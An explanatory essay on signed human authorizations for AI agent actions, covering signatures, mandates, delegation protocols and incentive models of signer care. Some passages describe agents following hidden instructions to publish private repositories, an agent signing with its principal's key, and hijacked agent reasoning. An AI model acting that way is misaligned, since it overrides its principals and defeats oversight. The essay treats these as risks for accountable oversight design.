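# Do signed human authorizations for AI actions make people more careful and more accountable?

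## What a signed authorization proves

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. It can pay bills, send messages, delete files or run code. When one of these actions goes wrong, it is often difficult to work out who wanted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

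Engineers and legal scholars have proposed that an AI agent act only under a signed authorization, meaning that a named person has approved the action, or a set of actions, with their own cryptographic key. Supporters hope that people will check a request more carefully before signing it, and that the right person will answer for the result. Sceptics expect people to sign without reading, and expect the key's owner to be blamed whether or not that person could have prevented the harm. Who is right depends partly on what a signature can show.

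### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a string of bits that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, sets out the procedure. The signer first obtains two mathematically linked values, a private key to keep secret and a public key that anyone may know. A hash function then condenses the message into a short value of fixed length, the digest. The signer's device combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, the recipient recalculates the digest from the message received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the digest. If it does, someone used the private key on exactly this message.

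A public key doesn't identify its owner. The recipient also needs a certificate, in which a trusted third party vouches for whose key it is. Without one, NIST points out, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States.

### One invoice, signed and then altered

Suppose an agent handles a company's bills and wants to pay €4,820 to a printer whose account number ends in 1203. The agent prepares the payment order, the principal signs it on her phone, and the bank checks her signature before it releases the money. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, but the arithmetic can be followed with small ones. In RSA, one of the methods that the NIST standard approves, let the public key be the pair 3233 and 17, and the private key 2753. As a toy hash function, add the amount to the last four digits of the account number, divide by 3233 and keep the remainder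 (written "mod"):

(4820 + 1203) mod 3233 = 2790

The phone signs by raising this digest to the power of the private key:

2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 65

The bank receives the order and the signature, 65. It does not know the private key and does not need it. It raises the signature to the power of 17:

65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790

That matches the digest the bank calculates from the order itself, so the bank pays.

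If a thief or a malfunctioning agent changes one digit on the way to the bank, so that the order reads €9,820, the digest becomes (9820 + 1203) mod 3233 = 1324. The signature still yields 2790, so the check fails and the bank refuses the order. A thief would need the private key to make a signature that fits the new amount.

In the toy version, an order for €8,053 also has the digest 2790, so the old signature would fit it. With a proper hash function, nobody can feasibly find two messages that share a digest. The toy key is also easy to break, because 3233 is easily factored into 53 times 61, and anyone who has those factors can work out the private key in a few minutes. A proper key is far too long for anyone to recover its private half. Even with real keys, a valid order would still be valid if somebody presented it a second time, so payment systems add something that a bank will accept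 only once, such as a serial number.

European payment law has a rule very close to this example. For online payments that need strong authentication, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either makes the code invalid. The recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), list digital signatures among the ways to produce such a code. The bank or other provider must also make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and protect the displayed information from tampering. These duties matter because a signature covers what the device signed, and a compromised device can show one payment on the screen while it signs another.

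### Approving one action or setting limits in advance

The signed invoice is a per-action approval, in which the principal authorizes one specific action just before it happens. She could instead sign a mandate, which authorizes the agent in advance to act within set limits without asking again. The mandate might read "pay this printer's invoices, up to €5,000 each, until 31 December".

Mandates existed before AI agents did. Under the same EU regulation, a customer who sets up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee has to authenticate once, and the bank may let the later payments through without asking again. The bank may also skip authentication for payments to anyone on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. A customer who sets up a series knows the amount and payee of every later payment, whereas a list of trusted beneficiaries fixes only who may receive money.

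The main argument for mandates is that agents take too many actions for people to approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that this becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise calls approval of every action impossible "by construction" for an agent that works through a long task. That slightly overstates the problem, since a program can always wait for an answer, but approving every action would take so much of a person's time that it would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

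A mandate needs a chain of signatures to connect the principal to the agent's action. In a simple version, the principal signs a mandate containing the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent pays an invoice, it signs the payment order with its private key and attaches the mandate. The bank checks both signatures, then checks that the order falls within the limits. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, it signs another authorization, which should be narrower than its own. Anyone with the full set of records can trace the payment back through the signatures to the principal.

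*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, bases much of its argument on such a trail. Investigators of an unauthorized purchase could find the credential behind it and trace the delegations back to a master key and a human principal. They would not have to decide whether "the same" agent had existed over time, which is hard to determine for software that runs in many copies. If a link is missing, the result is what Surapani and colleagues call the attribution gap, an action with a valid credential that nobody can connect to a task a person authorized. They consider such an action more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

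The drawback of a mandate is that the principal signs limits rather than each action. If the printer bills the company twice for one job and the agent pays both bills, both payments are within the mandate and every signature in the chain is valid, though the principal would have refused the second payment had she seen it. The records prove that she set the limits, but they don't show whether she would have approved a particular payment made within them.

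### What the record leaves open

If a dispute arises six months later, and the certificate is valid and the log intact, the company's records can show that the principal's key was used to sign this text and that nobody has altered it since. Proving when it was signed takes more evidence, because a date inside the order is only the signer's own statement. The parties will want an independent record of the time, such as the bank's log or a time-stamping service that signs the digest together with the time.

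A signed authorization provides what engineers call non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and existing technology achieves it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect. They consider this an open problem for agents, because an AI model's reasoning comes between the task a person approved and the action that followed, and leaves no cryptographic trace. They do not think more cryptography can solve the problem.

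The "holder" in the first kind may not be the person the key was issued to, because thieves steal keys and colleagues share them. *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in the Canadian online law magazine Slaw, observes that people usually reach their strong keys through a user name and a password, which are much easier to break than the signature. McCullagh and Caelli's *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (2000) notes that a witness can watch a person sign on paper, whereas checking a digital signature happens afterwards and shows only which key somebody used. An AI agent with unrestricted access to its principal's computer may also be able to reach the signing key, and a signature it made for itself would look the same as the principal's.

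Lawmakers have at times assumed more from a digital signature than the technology supports. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 presumed that the person named in an approved certificate had intended to be bound by the document. Critics objected that ordinary users cannot tell whether their machines are secure, and the state later replaced the act with a more flexible law. As Slaw explains, a signer who admits the signature can still plead duress, incapacity or a mistake of fact, and only a court can decide whether that plea succeeds.

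The record also doesn't show that the signer read anything. Cryptocurrency wallets are a useful comparison because their users already sign individual transactions with a private key. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) tested 30 people, most of them with more than a year's experience of wallets, on eight signature requests. Twelve (40.0%) signed a phishing request, and 13 (43.3%) signed an ordinary request for permission to spend. Participants seem to have judged requests more by familiar appearance and tone than by what the signature would permit. All of those signatures would have passed a bank's check, though the sample was small and the participants knew the tasks were part of a study.

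Someone who reads an approval prompt carefully may still not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a prompt to approve the routine command "python3 setup.py". Whoever approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not display. A signature over the command would cover only the command's text, not the script's contents. Designers could have the principal sign a digest of the script too, which would stop anyone from swapping the file afterwards, but she still might not know what the file contained.

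The same difficulty exists at the agent's end of the chain. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that secure hardware can confirm that an agent is running the code its operator loaded, but cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from reasoning an attacker has hijacked. The paper leaves open whether cryptography can ever prove intent.

A valid signature does not prove that the signer could have refused. An employee who has to clear two hundred requests before lunch cannot, for practical purposes, refuse them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies a test called tracing, which requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager whom a company names as responsible, but who can neither understand nor change the system, fails this test even though the manager's signature would be valid.

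Surapani and colleagues see two ways to narrow the gap between showing that a key was used and showing what its holder intended. One is to prove formally that the final action falls within the original instruction, which is hard when the instruction is in ordinary language. The other is to have a person approve the consequential actions. This works only if the person examines the actions before approving them, and a signature doesn't show that they did.

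### Care and accountability

Does signing change how carefully people check beforehand, and does it improve accountability afterwards? These questions may have different answers.

Care here means how well a person tells harmful actions from harmless ones before approving them. Someone who refuses every request is showing reluctance rather than care, because they block harmful and useful actions without distinguishing between them. An experiment on signing therefore has to count wrongly refused actions as well as wrongly approved ones, so that researchers can tell care from reluctance.

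Two failures of care, rubber-stamping and automation bias, come up constantly in this subject. Rubber-stamping is approving something without an examination that could have changed the decision, even if the person looks at the screen for some time. An accountant is rubber-stamping if she passes the fortieth invoice of the morning because she passed the first thirty-nine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to take its silence as an all-clear, instead of checking other available information. The accountant shows this bias if she passes an invoice because the agent did not flag it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Surapani and colleagues also expect too many confirmations to produce mechanical approval, and recommend that systems ask for confirmation only on decisions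 that matter.

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain a decision to others and face consequences for it. It requires attribution, which means knowing which person, agent or key an action came from, and a chain of signatures provides much of that. It also requires someone to ask for the explanation, and a fair judgment of what the signer could have known. Signatures might therefore help a company a great deal when it investigates a bad payment, even if its staff checked no more carefully than before. They might also make staff more careful, and the company could still blame the wrong person, such as a clerk who signed what a badly designed prompt showed her.

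Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which people sign authorizations for an AI agent and later have to answer for them. A renewed search of the preprint server arXiv found none. The closest study is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. The design is directly relevant to choosing between per-action approval and mandates, but no group signed anything. To isolate the effect of a signature, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same requests on the same screens, have one group click and the other sign by name, and then call people from both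 to explain what they had approved.

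## Proposals for signing AI agents' actions

Most of the proposals build on the standards behind everyday web logins. When someone lets a calendar app read their flight bookings, the airline's website typically gives the app a limited-access token under OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting one service access to data on another. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with information about who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts both standards for AI agents.

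One proposed design uses three tokens. A login provider, such as Google, issues the first, which identifies the user. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A bank that receives all three can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent represents, and what that person has permitted.

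### The case for a clear chain

Without such a token, an agent's access to a website often looks like an ordinary login. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the physician's credentials. The agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment and makes a diagnosis from the text alone. It adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent's credentials had listed its limitations, the portal could have requested that a human review the recording.

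They also argue for delegation tokens on legal grounds. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may be liable for an act it never authorized if a reasonable outsider thought the representative had permission. The doctrine spares outsiders from investigating every representative they meet, but nobody knows how courts will apply it to AI agents. A delegation token would let outsiders check the agent's actual authority instead of relying on appearances.

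By checking the token, the bank would know before paying that the principal had authorized this kind of payment. The principal would have a defence against impostors, and against an agent that exceeded its limits, because anyone who checked the token would have seen those limits. If the bank and the principal later disagreed, they could consult the same record, regardless of what the company running the agent had chosen to log.

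The argument is weaker on what the principal understood. South and colleagues write that the user's signature ensures the user "knowingly granted" the listed privileges, but a signature shows that someone used a key, not what they intended. In their design, a user might write that the agent may edit the folders for one project but not the financial folders, and a language model translates this into formal access rules, which the user reviews, corrects and approves. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation and that longer rules are harder to verify. Like Surapani and colleagues, they warn of "prompt fatigue" and would reserve human confirmation for rare or sensitive actions.

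### Recording who approved what

A single token doesn't show what happens when agents pass work to one another. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol to record these hand-overs. A person authorizes a session once, for 24 hours by default. The authorization names the person, describes the task in ordinary language and lists limits, such as whether the agents may use the network. Each agent then adds a signed entry describing what it is about to do.

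Suppose one agent asks a second to read a company's invoices, and the second asks a third to pay them. The signature on the third entry covers that entry, the original authorization, and the first two entries with their signatures. If somebody later deletes or rewrites the second entry, the third entry's signature will fail verification. Anyone with the right public key and the session's identifier can check the chain offline, and Dalugoda estimates that checking ten entries takes less than two milliseconds.

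In version 0.1, however, the token's issuer makes every signature in the chain with one key. The issuer may be an organization rather than the person who gave the approval, so the signature on the authorization may prove only that a company recorded an employee's approval. Because the agents don't sign with their own keys, whoever controls the issuer's key could also make a new chain in which every signature is valid. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version.

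The protocol records limits but does not enforce them. A hijacked agent could add a misleading description of its action to a valid chain. The protocol also does not specify what the person sees before authorizing a session. One company could show a detailed list of permissions and another a single button, and both could produce the same token.

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) is more concerned that the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent, could change the agent's instructions after the user has approved them. Nelson's protocol, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires the operator to show the user the agent's instructions along with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time limit. The user signs all of these with their own key. The signed receipt then goes into a log where each entry contains a hash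 of the previous one, so removing or inserting an entry breaks the chain. The agent may not act until the log has confirmed the receipt.

Before each action, the software hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the hash the user signed. If they differ, it blocks the action, so an operator who quietly changes the instructions can't proceed without bypassing the check. The software also checks the time limit, the permissions and whether the user has withdrawn the receipt.

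Nelson also points out that people who set permissions before seeing an agent work may grant too much, or may grant too little and then widen the permissions in frustration when the agent keeps failing. The draft proposes a trial run with mock data. The software lists everything the agent tried to use and writes a plain-language summary, with warnings about deletions, payments and other risky operations. For an invoice agent, the summary might show that it reads email and makes payments but never deletes a file. The user can then remove permissions before signing.

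This should give people a better basis for deciding, if they use it. But the draft also offers a "guided mode", for operators who don't require manual review, that automatically runs the trial, drafts the permissions, approves them and completes the process. The draft specifies extra fields for receipts from a trial run, including the number of operations observed and any warnings, but none of them records whether anybody read the summary.

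If an agent needs to do something outside its permissions, it can ask the user to sign a "micro-receipt" for that one action. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could send many such requests in quick succession until the user stopped reviewing them, and recommends a minimum interval between requests. That would slow the attack down, but the user could still sign each request without reading it.

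### Blocking actions and asking for approval

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) checks an agent's requests at a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent sends every request to the proxy, and the tools accept requests only from it. The principal signs a mandate made up of grants. Each grant names a tool, sets conditions on its use and assigns it to one of three classes: "auto", "confirm" or "forbid".

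A company could use this to let its agent pay a printer up to €1,000 automatically and require confirmation for payments between €1,000 and €5,000. An €800 invoice would go through, a €4,820 invoice would need a person's confirmation, and a payment to an unknown account would fail because the proxy refuses any request that no grant covers. The proxy doesn't use a language model to check requests, so instructions hidden in an invoice can't override its rules.

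If the agent delegates work, the second agent's mandate must be no broader than the first agent's. Racioppi writes this as Σ′ ⊆ Σ and V′ ⊆ V, where Σ is the set of permitted actions, V is the period of validity and the primes denote the second mandate. An action that needed confirmation under the first mandate can't become automatic under the second.

The proxy records every decision in a log. For record number i, it calculates

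hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and ‖ means joining the two together before applying the hash function H. Changing an old record changes every hash after it. The company operating the proxy could still recalculate them all, so the system periodically gets an outside service to timestamp the log. Records made since the last timestamp remain vulnerable, as Racioppi acknowledges.

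When a request needs confirmation, the reviewer sees it beside the relevant clause of the mandate. This is better than a block of code because the reviewer can quickly compare the amount and payee with the limits. It would not help much with the printer's double billing, because both requests would match the clause. Racioppi describes the principal's signature on the mandate and a log of decisions, but no separate signature by the person who confirms a request.

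*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adds that signature. It uses passkeys, which are key pairs that a phone or computer creates for a particular website and the owner unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint. The person sees a plain-language version of the mandate and signs it with a passkey. The agent then signs routine requests with its own key, and a flag marks them as within the mandate.

For actions that the mandate lists as needing approval, the software sends a summary to the person's phone. The passkey then signs a hash of that request, and a second flag shows that a human approved it. A single-use challenge in the request prevents anyone from reusing the approval. An investigator could later tell which payments somebody approved individually and which merely fell within a mandate, and would know which ones to ask that person about.

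The person still depends on software to describe the mandate or the request accurately. Ganesan has not built a full version and says that whether people review these prompts carefully "needs user studies".

### Signed mandates for shopping

The payment industry has reason to want signed authorizations because customers, merchants and banks already argue about who approved a purchase. Google developed a set of rules called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard describes as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that promotes passkeys, announced that it would draw on both to develop standards for purchases by agents.

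AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes purchases the user approves directly from purchases the agent makes while the user is away. In the first case, the merchant signs the basket's contents and price. The shopping agent then prepares one mandate for the merchant and another for the payment companies, and a "Trusted Surface" shows both to the user for approval. The Trusted Surface must run on deterministic software, because a language model might describe the purchase wrongly. The sample screen in AP2's *Agent Authorization* lists the merchant, quantity, price and total for one Holland Lop rabbit at $150.

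When the user is away, the agent needs an "open" mandate that sets limits in advance. In one of AP2's examples, the mandate allows an agent to buy a particular limited-edition shoe from a named merchant within an hour. Once the agent finds the shoe, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates to the merchant and the payment companies to check.

Under Verifiable Intent, software enforces the customer's limits on amount, payee and merchant, but treats descriptions such as colour and size as information only. A pair of shoes in the wrong size could therefore pass every check unless the limits identify the exact item.

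Under AP2, a mandate may be signed by the company that provides the agent instead of by the user. In one of the protocol's two options, the user approves the mandate with a digital credential. In the other, the provider shows the user the mandate, obtains their consent and signs with its own key. The provider must prevent the agent from accessing that key, but the merchant still has to trust the provider's word that the user agreed. If the user denies agreeing, the signature is evidence only that the provider claimed to have consent, and the provider may have its own reasons to avoid blame.

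Companies keep these records for disputes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, says someone may need to verify a mandate days or months afterwards. AP2 treats a verified set of mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user saw. These records are stronger evidence of what the screen should have shown, since the mandate doesn't record whether the user looked. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

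### Tracing an agent without naming its owner

Revealing the person behind an agent to every website it uses creates a privacy problem. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state system that lets a business check that a verified person stands behind an agent without learning who it is. The person first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a facial check. The ministry sends a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number but not the person's name. The person then links each agent to their record at the Center, which issues a credential for the agent's key.

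When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that it has such a credential, and the service stores the proof. To identify the agent's owner, a legal authority must compel the Center to disclose the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. Neither agency can identify the owner alone, but this protection relies on the separation between the agencies rather than on mathematics. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can identify the owner.

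Some proponents of signing agents' actions argue that monitoring, reputation and safety controls are useful, but that someone harmed by an agent also needs a specific legal person to hold responsible. The person identified may still be the wrong one, such as a "straw principal" who lent their name to somebody else. If several sub-agents share one key, investigators also can't tell which of them acted.

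In this system, a person approves a link to an agent but doesn't approve its actions or set limits on them. The records could show whose agent sent a payment, but they wouldn't help determine whether the owner wanted it sent.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who signs | What they sign | How often a person approves | What the person sees | Who can check it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens, South and colleagues | The user | The agent's identity, permissions and expiry date | Once per delegation, plus sensitive actions | Access rules that a model drafted from the user's words | Services that trust the login provider |
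| Human Delegation Provenance, Dalugoda | The token's issuer, for the authorization and each hand-over | The task, its limits and a summary of each hand-over | Once per session, and again to widen the limits | Not specified | Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier |
| Delegation receipts, Nelson | The user | The operator's instructions, permissions, prohibitions and time limit | Once per receipt, plus actions outside it | Instructions and limits, sometimes with a summary of a trial run | Anyone with access to the log |
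| Mandato, Racioppi | The principal | Permitted tools, conditions and quotas | Once per mandate, plus each "confirm" action | For a "confirm" action, the request beside the relevant clause | Auditors with the log and the public keys |
| Agent Authenticator, Ganesan | The approver's passkey, and the agent's key for each request | The mandate, and the exact request where it needs approval | Once per mandate, plus listed actions | A plain-language mandate or a summary of the action | Services the agent contacts, and auditors of the log |
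| Payment mandates, AP2 | The user or the agent's provider, and the agent if the user is away | An exact purchase, or limits on a later one | Each purchase, or once per set of limits | The purchase or the limits, on a screen that no language model runs | The merchant and the payment companies |
| Anonymous but traceable agents, He and colleagues | The State Information Center for the link, and the agent's key for each call | The link to a verified person, then proof of that link | Once per agent | An identity check, then a request to link the agent | Services can confirm the link, and a legal authority can find the person |

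Most of these designs combine a mandate with approval of selected actions. People have to read a set of limits and imagine what an agent might do, and also read specific requests and notice what is wrong with them.

### Which benefits depend on careful reading

None of these documents reports a test on people. Nelson lists 1,251 software tests of a prototype, and He and colleagues describe a system in internal testing but give no measurements of its use. The designs also go well beyond common practice. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems that found only one that cryptographically signed requests.

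Some benefits don't depend on how people behave when they sign. A bank can reject a forged or altered payment order even if the principal never reads anything. If an operator changes its instructions, a signed copy shows what the user originally received. A customer who set a limit of €5,000 can prove it after an agent spends €9,000, and a merchant can prove that a purchase was within the limit.

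Users don't need to have read an authorization carefully to withdraw it either, but somebody has to notice a problem first. In Nelson's protocol, the user signs a withdrawal and publishes it in the log, and the draft recommends that the withdrawal reach everyone checking receipts within 60 seconds. Racioppi's proxy refuses requests if its list of withdrawn mandates is out of date. Dalugoda's protocol has no such list and relies on tokens expiring or sessions ending, so it offers less help to someone who discovers a problem an hour into a 24-hour authorization.

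Ganesan's analysis of past security incidents shows that some protections within a single design can depend more on human care than others. In 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If the keys had been locked inside secure hardware, the packages could not have copied them, however careless the developers were. In another incident, hidden instructions led an agent to publish the contents of private code repositories. A mandate restricted to certain repositories could have prevented this, but only if the developer had chosen that restriction instead of allowing access to everything.

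The third example is a worm that stole developers' credentials and published itself inside their software packages. Ganesan's design would stop the worm from using those credentials on other machines and require a person to approve each publication. If the worm made its request from the developer's own machine, stopping it would depend largely on whether the developer recognized the request as the worm's. A developer who routinely approved every release might approve that one too, and the log would then contain their valid signature on the malicious package.

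Racioppi plans to measure how people use the approval screen by recording the median time they take to confirm a request and how often they abandon one. Racioppi rightly notes that if people bypass a system of oversight, it exists "in name only". Most of the planned evaluation, however, concerns the software, including how much delay the proxy adds, whether the log misses any requests and how long it takes to verify a million records.

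But these two measurements can't show whether people are being careful. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds would score well on both confirmation time and abandoned requests. A slow response might mean that the reviewer checked the invoice against the company's records, or that they were away from their desk. To measure care, the pilot would need to include some harmful requests, as Yan's experiment did, and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

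## Why a signature could raise or lower care

Reading a request takes time, and most of the requests a working agent makes are harmless. A signer who thinks only of their own interests will read one if the trouble this might save them is worth more than the time it takes. As an illustration, let the signer inspect a request whenever

p · d · q · L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, and d is the chance that inspection would catch the harm. If a harmful action goes ahead, q is the chance that someone traces it to the signer and punishes them, and L is the signer's loss from that punishment. The time and effort of inspecting is c. A signature mainly raises q, because it makes an approval easier to trace and harder to deny.

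### When reading is worth the time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that reading requests catches half of the harmful ones, that two minutes of reading costs the approver $2, and that punishment would cost them $10,000. Without a signature, the chance of being traced and punished for approving a harmful request is 0.3. Reading a request then saves the approver 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $1.50 on average, which is less than $2, so they approve it unread. If a signature raises that chance to 0.9, reading saves $4.50 and becomes worthwhile. The break-even chance is 0.4.

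Suppose that only one request in 10,000 is harmful. The same signature raises the gain from reading from $0.15 to $0.45, and the signer still doesn't read. Even certain punishment would raise the gain to only $0.50. To get the signer to read at q = 0.9, the company would have to raise the punishment above $44,000 or make requests so clear that reading one costs less than $0.45.

People have less reason to check a more reliable agent. The signer may also have much less to lose than the company, and so may check less than the company would want. If a bad payment costs the company $100,000 and only one request in 10,000 is harmful, reading a request still saves the company an average of $5, but it saves the signer only 45 cents.

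q is the chance of tracing the harm to a person multiplied by the chance of punishing that person. Signatures help only with tracing. If a company traces 90% of bad approvals instead of 30%, but punishes only a third of the people it identifies, q rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With one harmful request in 1,000, the gain from reading is then at most $1.50. If the approval software already records which employee clicked the button, a signature may hardly change q.

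Mandates change the calculation because one reading covers many actions. If a mandate will cover 1,000 payments, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 9.5%. Even if reading the limits carefully would prevent only a tenth of such cases, it is worth about $86 to the signer at q = 0.9, enough to pay for more than an hour of reading. But d could easily be close to zero here, because few people reading "pay this printer's invoices, up to €5,000 each" would think of double billing.

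Real signers have to guess p and q. Months without an incident will probably lower their guess of p, whether or not the agent has become safer.

### Signatures as excuses

A signature can also protect the person who made it. Suppose that company policy tells approvers to open each request and sign it, and that anyone whose record contains both steps can say they followed the policy. If this excuses them in a share s of cases, whether or not they read anything, the gain from inspecting becomes

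p · d · q · (1 − s) · L

Without a signature, a quick reader whose inspection cost is $1 stands to gain $1.50, so they read. With a signature, q rises to 0.9, but if the excuse works 80% of the time, the gain falls to $4.50 × 0.2 = $0.90. That is less than the cost of inspection, so they stop reading. With these numbers, the signature weakens the incentive whenever the excuse works more than two-thirds of the time.

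An excuse that required evidence of inspection, such as a note of which purchase order the invoice matched, would encourage care, because only people who had looked could use it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter about judging the work of intelligence analysts, describes how hard such a requirement is to maintain. Critics worry that rules about procedure turn into ritual, or into a facade that deflects awkward questions from outsiders.

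### More than one signer

Companies often require two people to approve a large payment. In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 is harmful, reading a request costs $2, and q is 0.9. Suppose there are now two signers, each independently catches half of the harmful requests they read, and neither knows whether the other has looked.

If the company holds both signers fully responsible, both will read the requests. The first signer misses half of the harmful ones, so the second still gains $2.25 from reading, and together they catch 75%. A third signer would gain only about $1.13 from reading and would sign without doing so.

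If the company instead divides the blame, so that each loses $5,000, a signer gains $2.25 from reading when the colleague doesn't read and $1.13 when the colleague does. Each wants to read only if the other won't. They may settle into a pattern where one always reads and the other never does, which catches 50% of harmful requests, the same as a single careful signer. Without such a pattern, the balance is for each to read with a probability x that makes reading and not reading equally attractive:

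2.25 × (1 − x/2) = 2

This gives x = 2/9, so each signer reads about 22% of requests, and together they catch 21% of the harmful ones. Two signatures would then protect the company less than one would.

Signers may also have less reason to expose each other's mistakes. *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2021) studies this in auditing, where a US rule has required disclosure of each audit's lead partner by name since February 2017. In the paper's model, a client can press a partner for a favourable report, and the firm sometimes replaces the partner. A replacement who finds that the predecessor gave in to the client can report it, and investors will see the firm fire someone.

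If audit partners aren't named, investors who see a wrong report and no firing can't tell whether the partner has changed. They partly suspect the current partner, so a replacement can clear themselves by reporting their predecessor. If partners are named, investors already know that the replacement wasn't responsible, so the replacement gains less by speaking up. But naming also gives each partner more reason to resist pressure from the client, and either effect can be larger. In the model, naming makes audits worse only for medium-sized clients. The largest clients can press hard enough to get their way whether or not partners are named, and with the smallest clients, reporting a colleague does too little for a partner's reputation to be worthwhile.

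Similarly, employees who find a colleague's careless approval may feel less need to raise it if a log of signed approvals already shows that they had no part in it.

### The company's own checks

Signatures can also affect how employers behave. Lee and Levine (2020), in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, model the same disclosure rule but let the audit partnership choose how much to spend on internal quality control. Disclosure makes clients more likely to learn how a partner performed on earlier audits, which gives the partner more reason to do good work at any given level of internal control. But the partnership may also have less reason to maintain good controls, and overall audit quality can fall. Whether it does depends heavily on the strength of outside oversight. Basu and Shekhar, describing an earlier draft of the model, explain that the partnership uses costly monitoring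 to make partners work hard, and disclosure weakens its incentive to pay for that monitoring.

Suppose a company's software compares payments with purchase orders and stops 60% of harmful payments, while staff approve payments without reading them. If requiring signatures gets staff to read the payments and they catch half of the harmful ones the software misses, the company stops 80%. If the company then scraps the software because a named employee is now responsible for every payment, it stops only 50%, which is less than before it required signatures, even though its staff are more careful.

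In *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied US audit firms before the rule and found that internal controls can discipline people without any public naming. Lee and Levine's model implies that a trial of signed authorizations should measure what the company stops doing as well as what the signers start doing, though it doesn't predict that firms will always cut internal controls.

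### Refusing more without checking better

So far the signer has chosen between reading a request and approving it unread, but they can also refuse it unread. Suppose a refusal costs the signer $5 in complaints and delays. With one harmful request in 1,000 and q at 0.3, approving a request unread carries an expected loss of $3. Reading it costs $3.50, which is $2 of time plus an expected loss of $1.50 from harm the signer misses. The signer therefore approves everything unread. If a signature raises q to 0.9, approving unread costs $9, reading costs $6.50, and refusing still costs $5, so the signer refuses everything unread.

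A manager who counted only harmful actions would think the signature had worked perfectly. The table gives five ways of handling 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person tells them apart no better than chance.

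| How the signer decides | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 9,900 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one in twenty at random | 5 | 495 | 0 |
| Refuses one in five at random | 20 | 1,980 | 0 |
| Reads, and refuses only when fairly sure | 50 | 99 | 2.3 |
| Reads equally well, but refuses when in doubt | 75 | 495 | 2.3 |
| Reads better, and refuses only when fairly sure | 75 | 99 | 3.0 |

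The signer who refuses at random stops four times as much harm by refusing four times as many requests, but is no more careful. The two signers who each stop 75 harmful requests also differ, since one blocks five times as many useful requests as the other. If harm would be very serious, a company might reasonably prefer the signer who refuses when in doubt, but it would be choosing that signer for reluctance rather than care.

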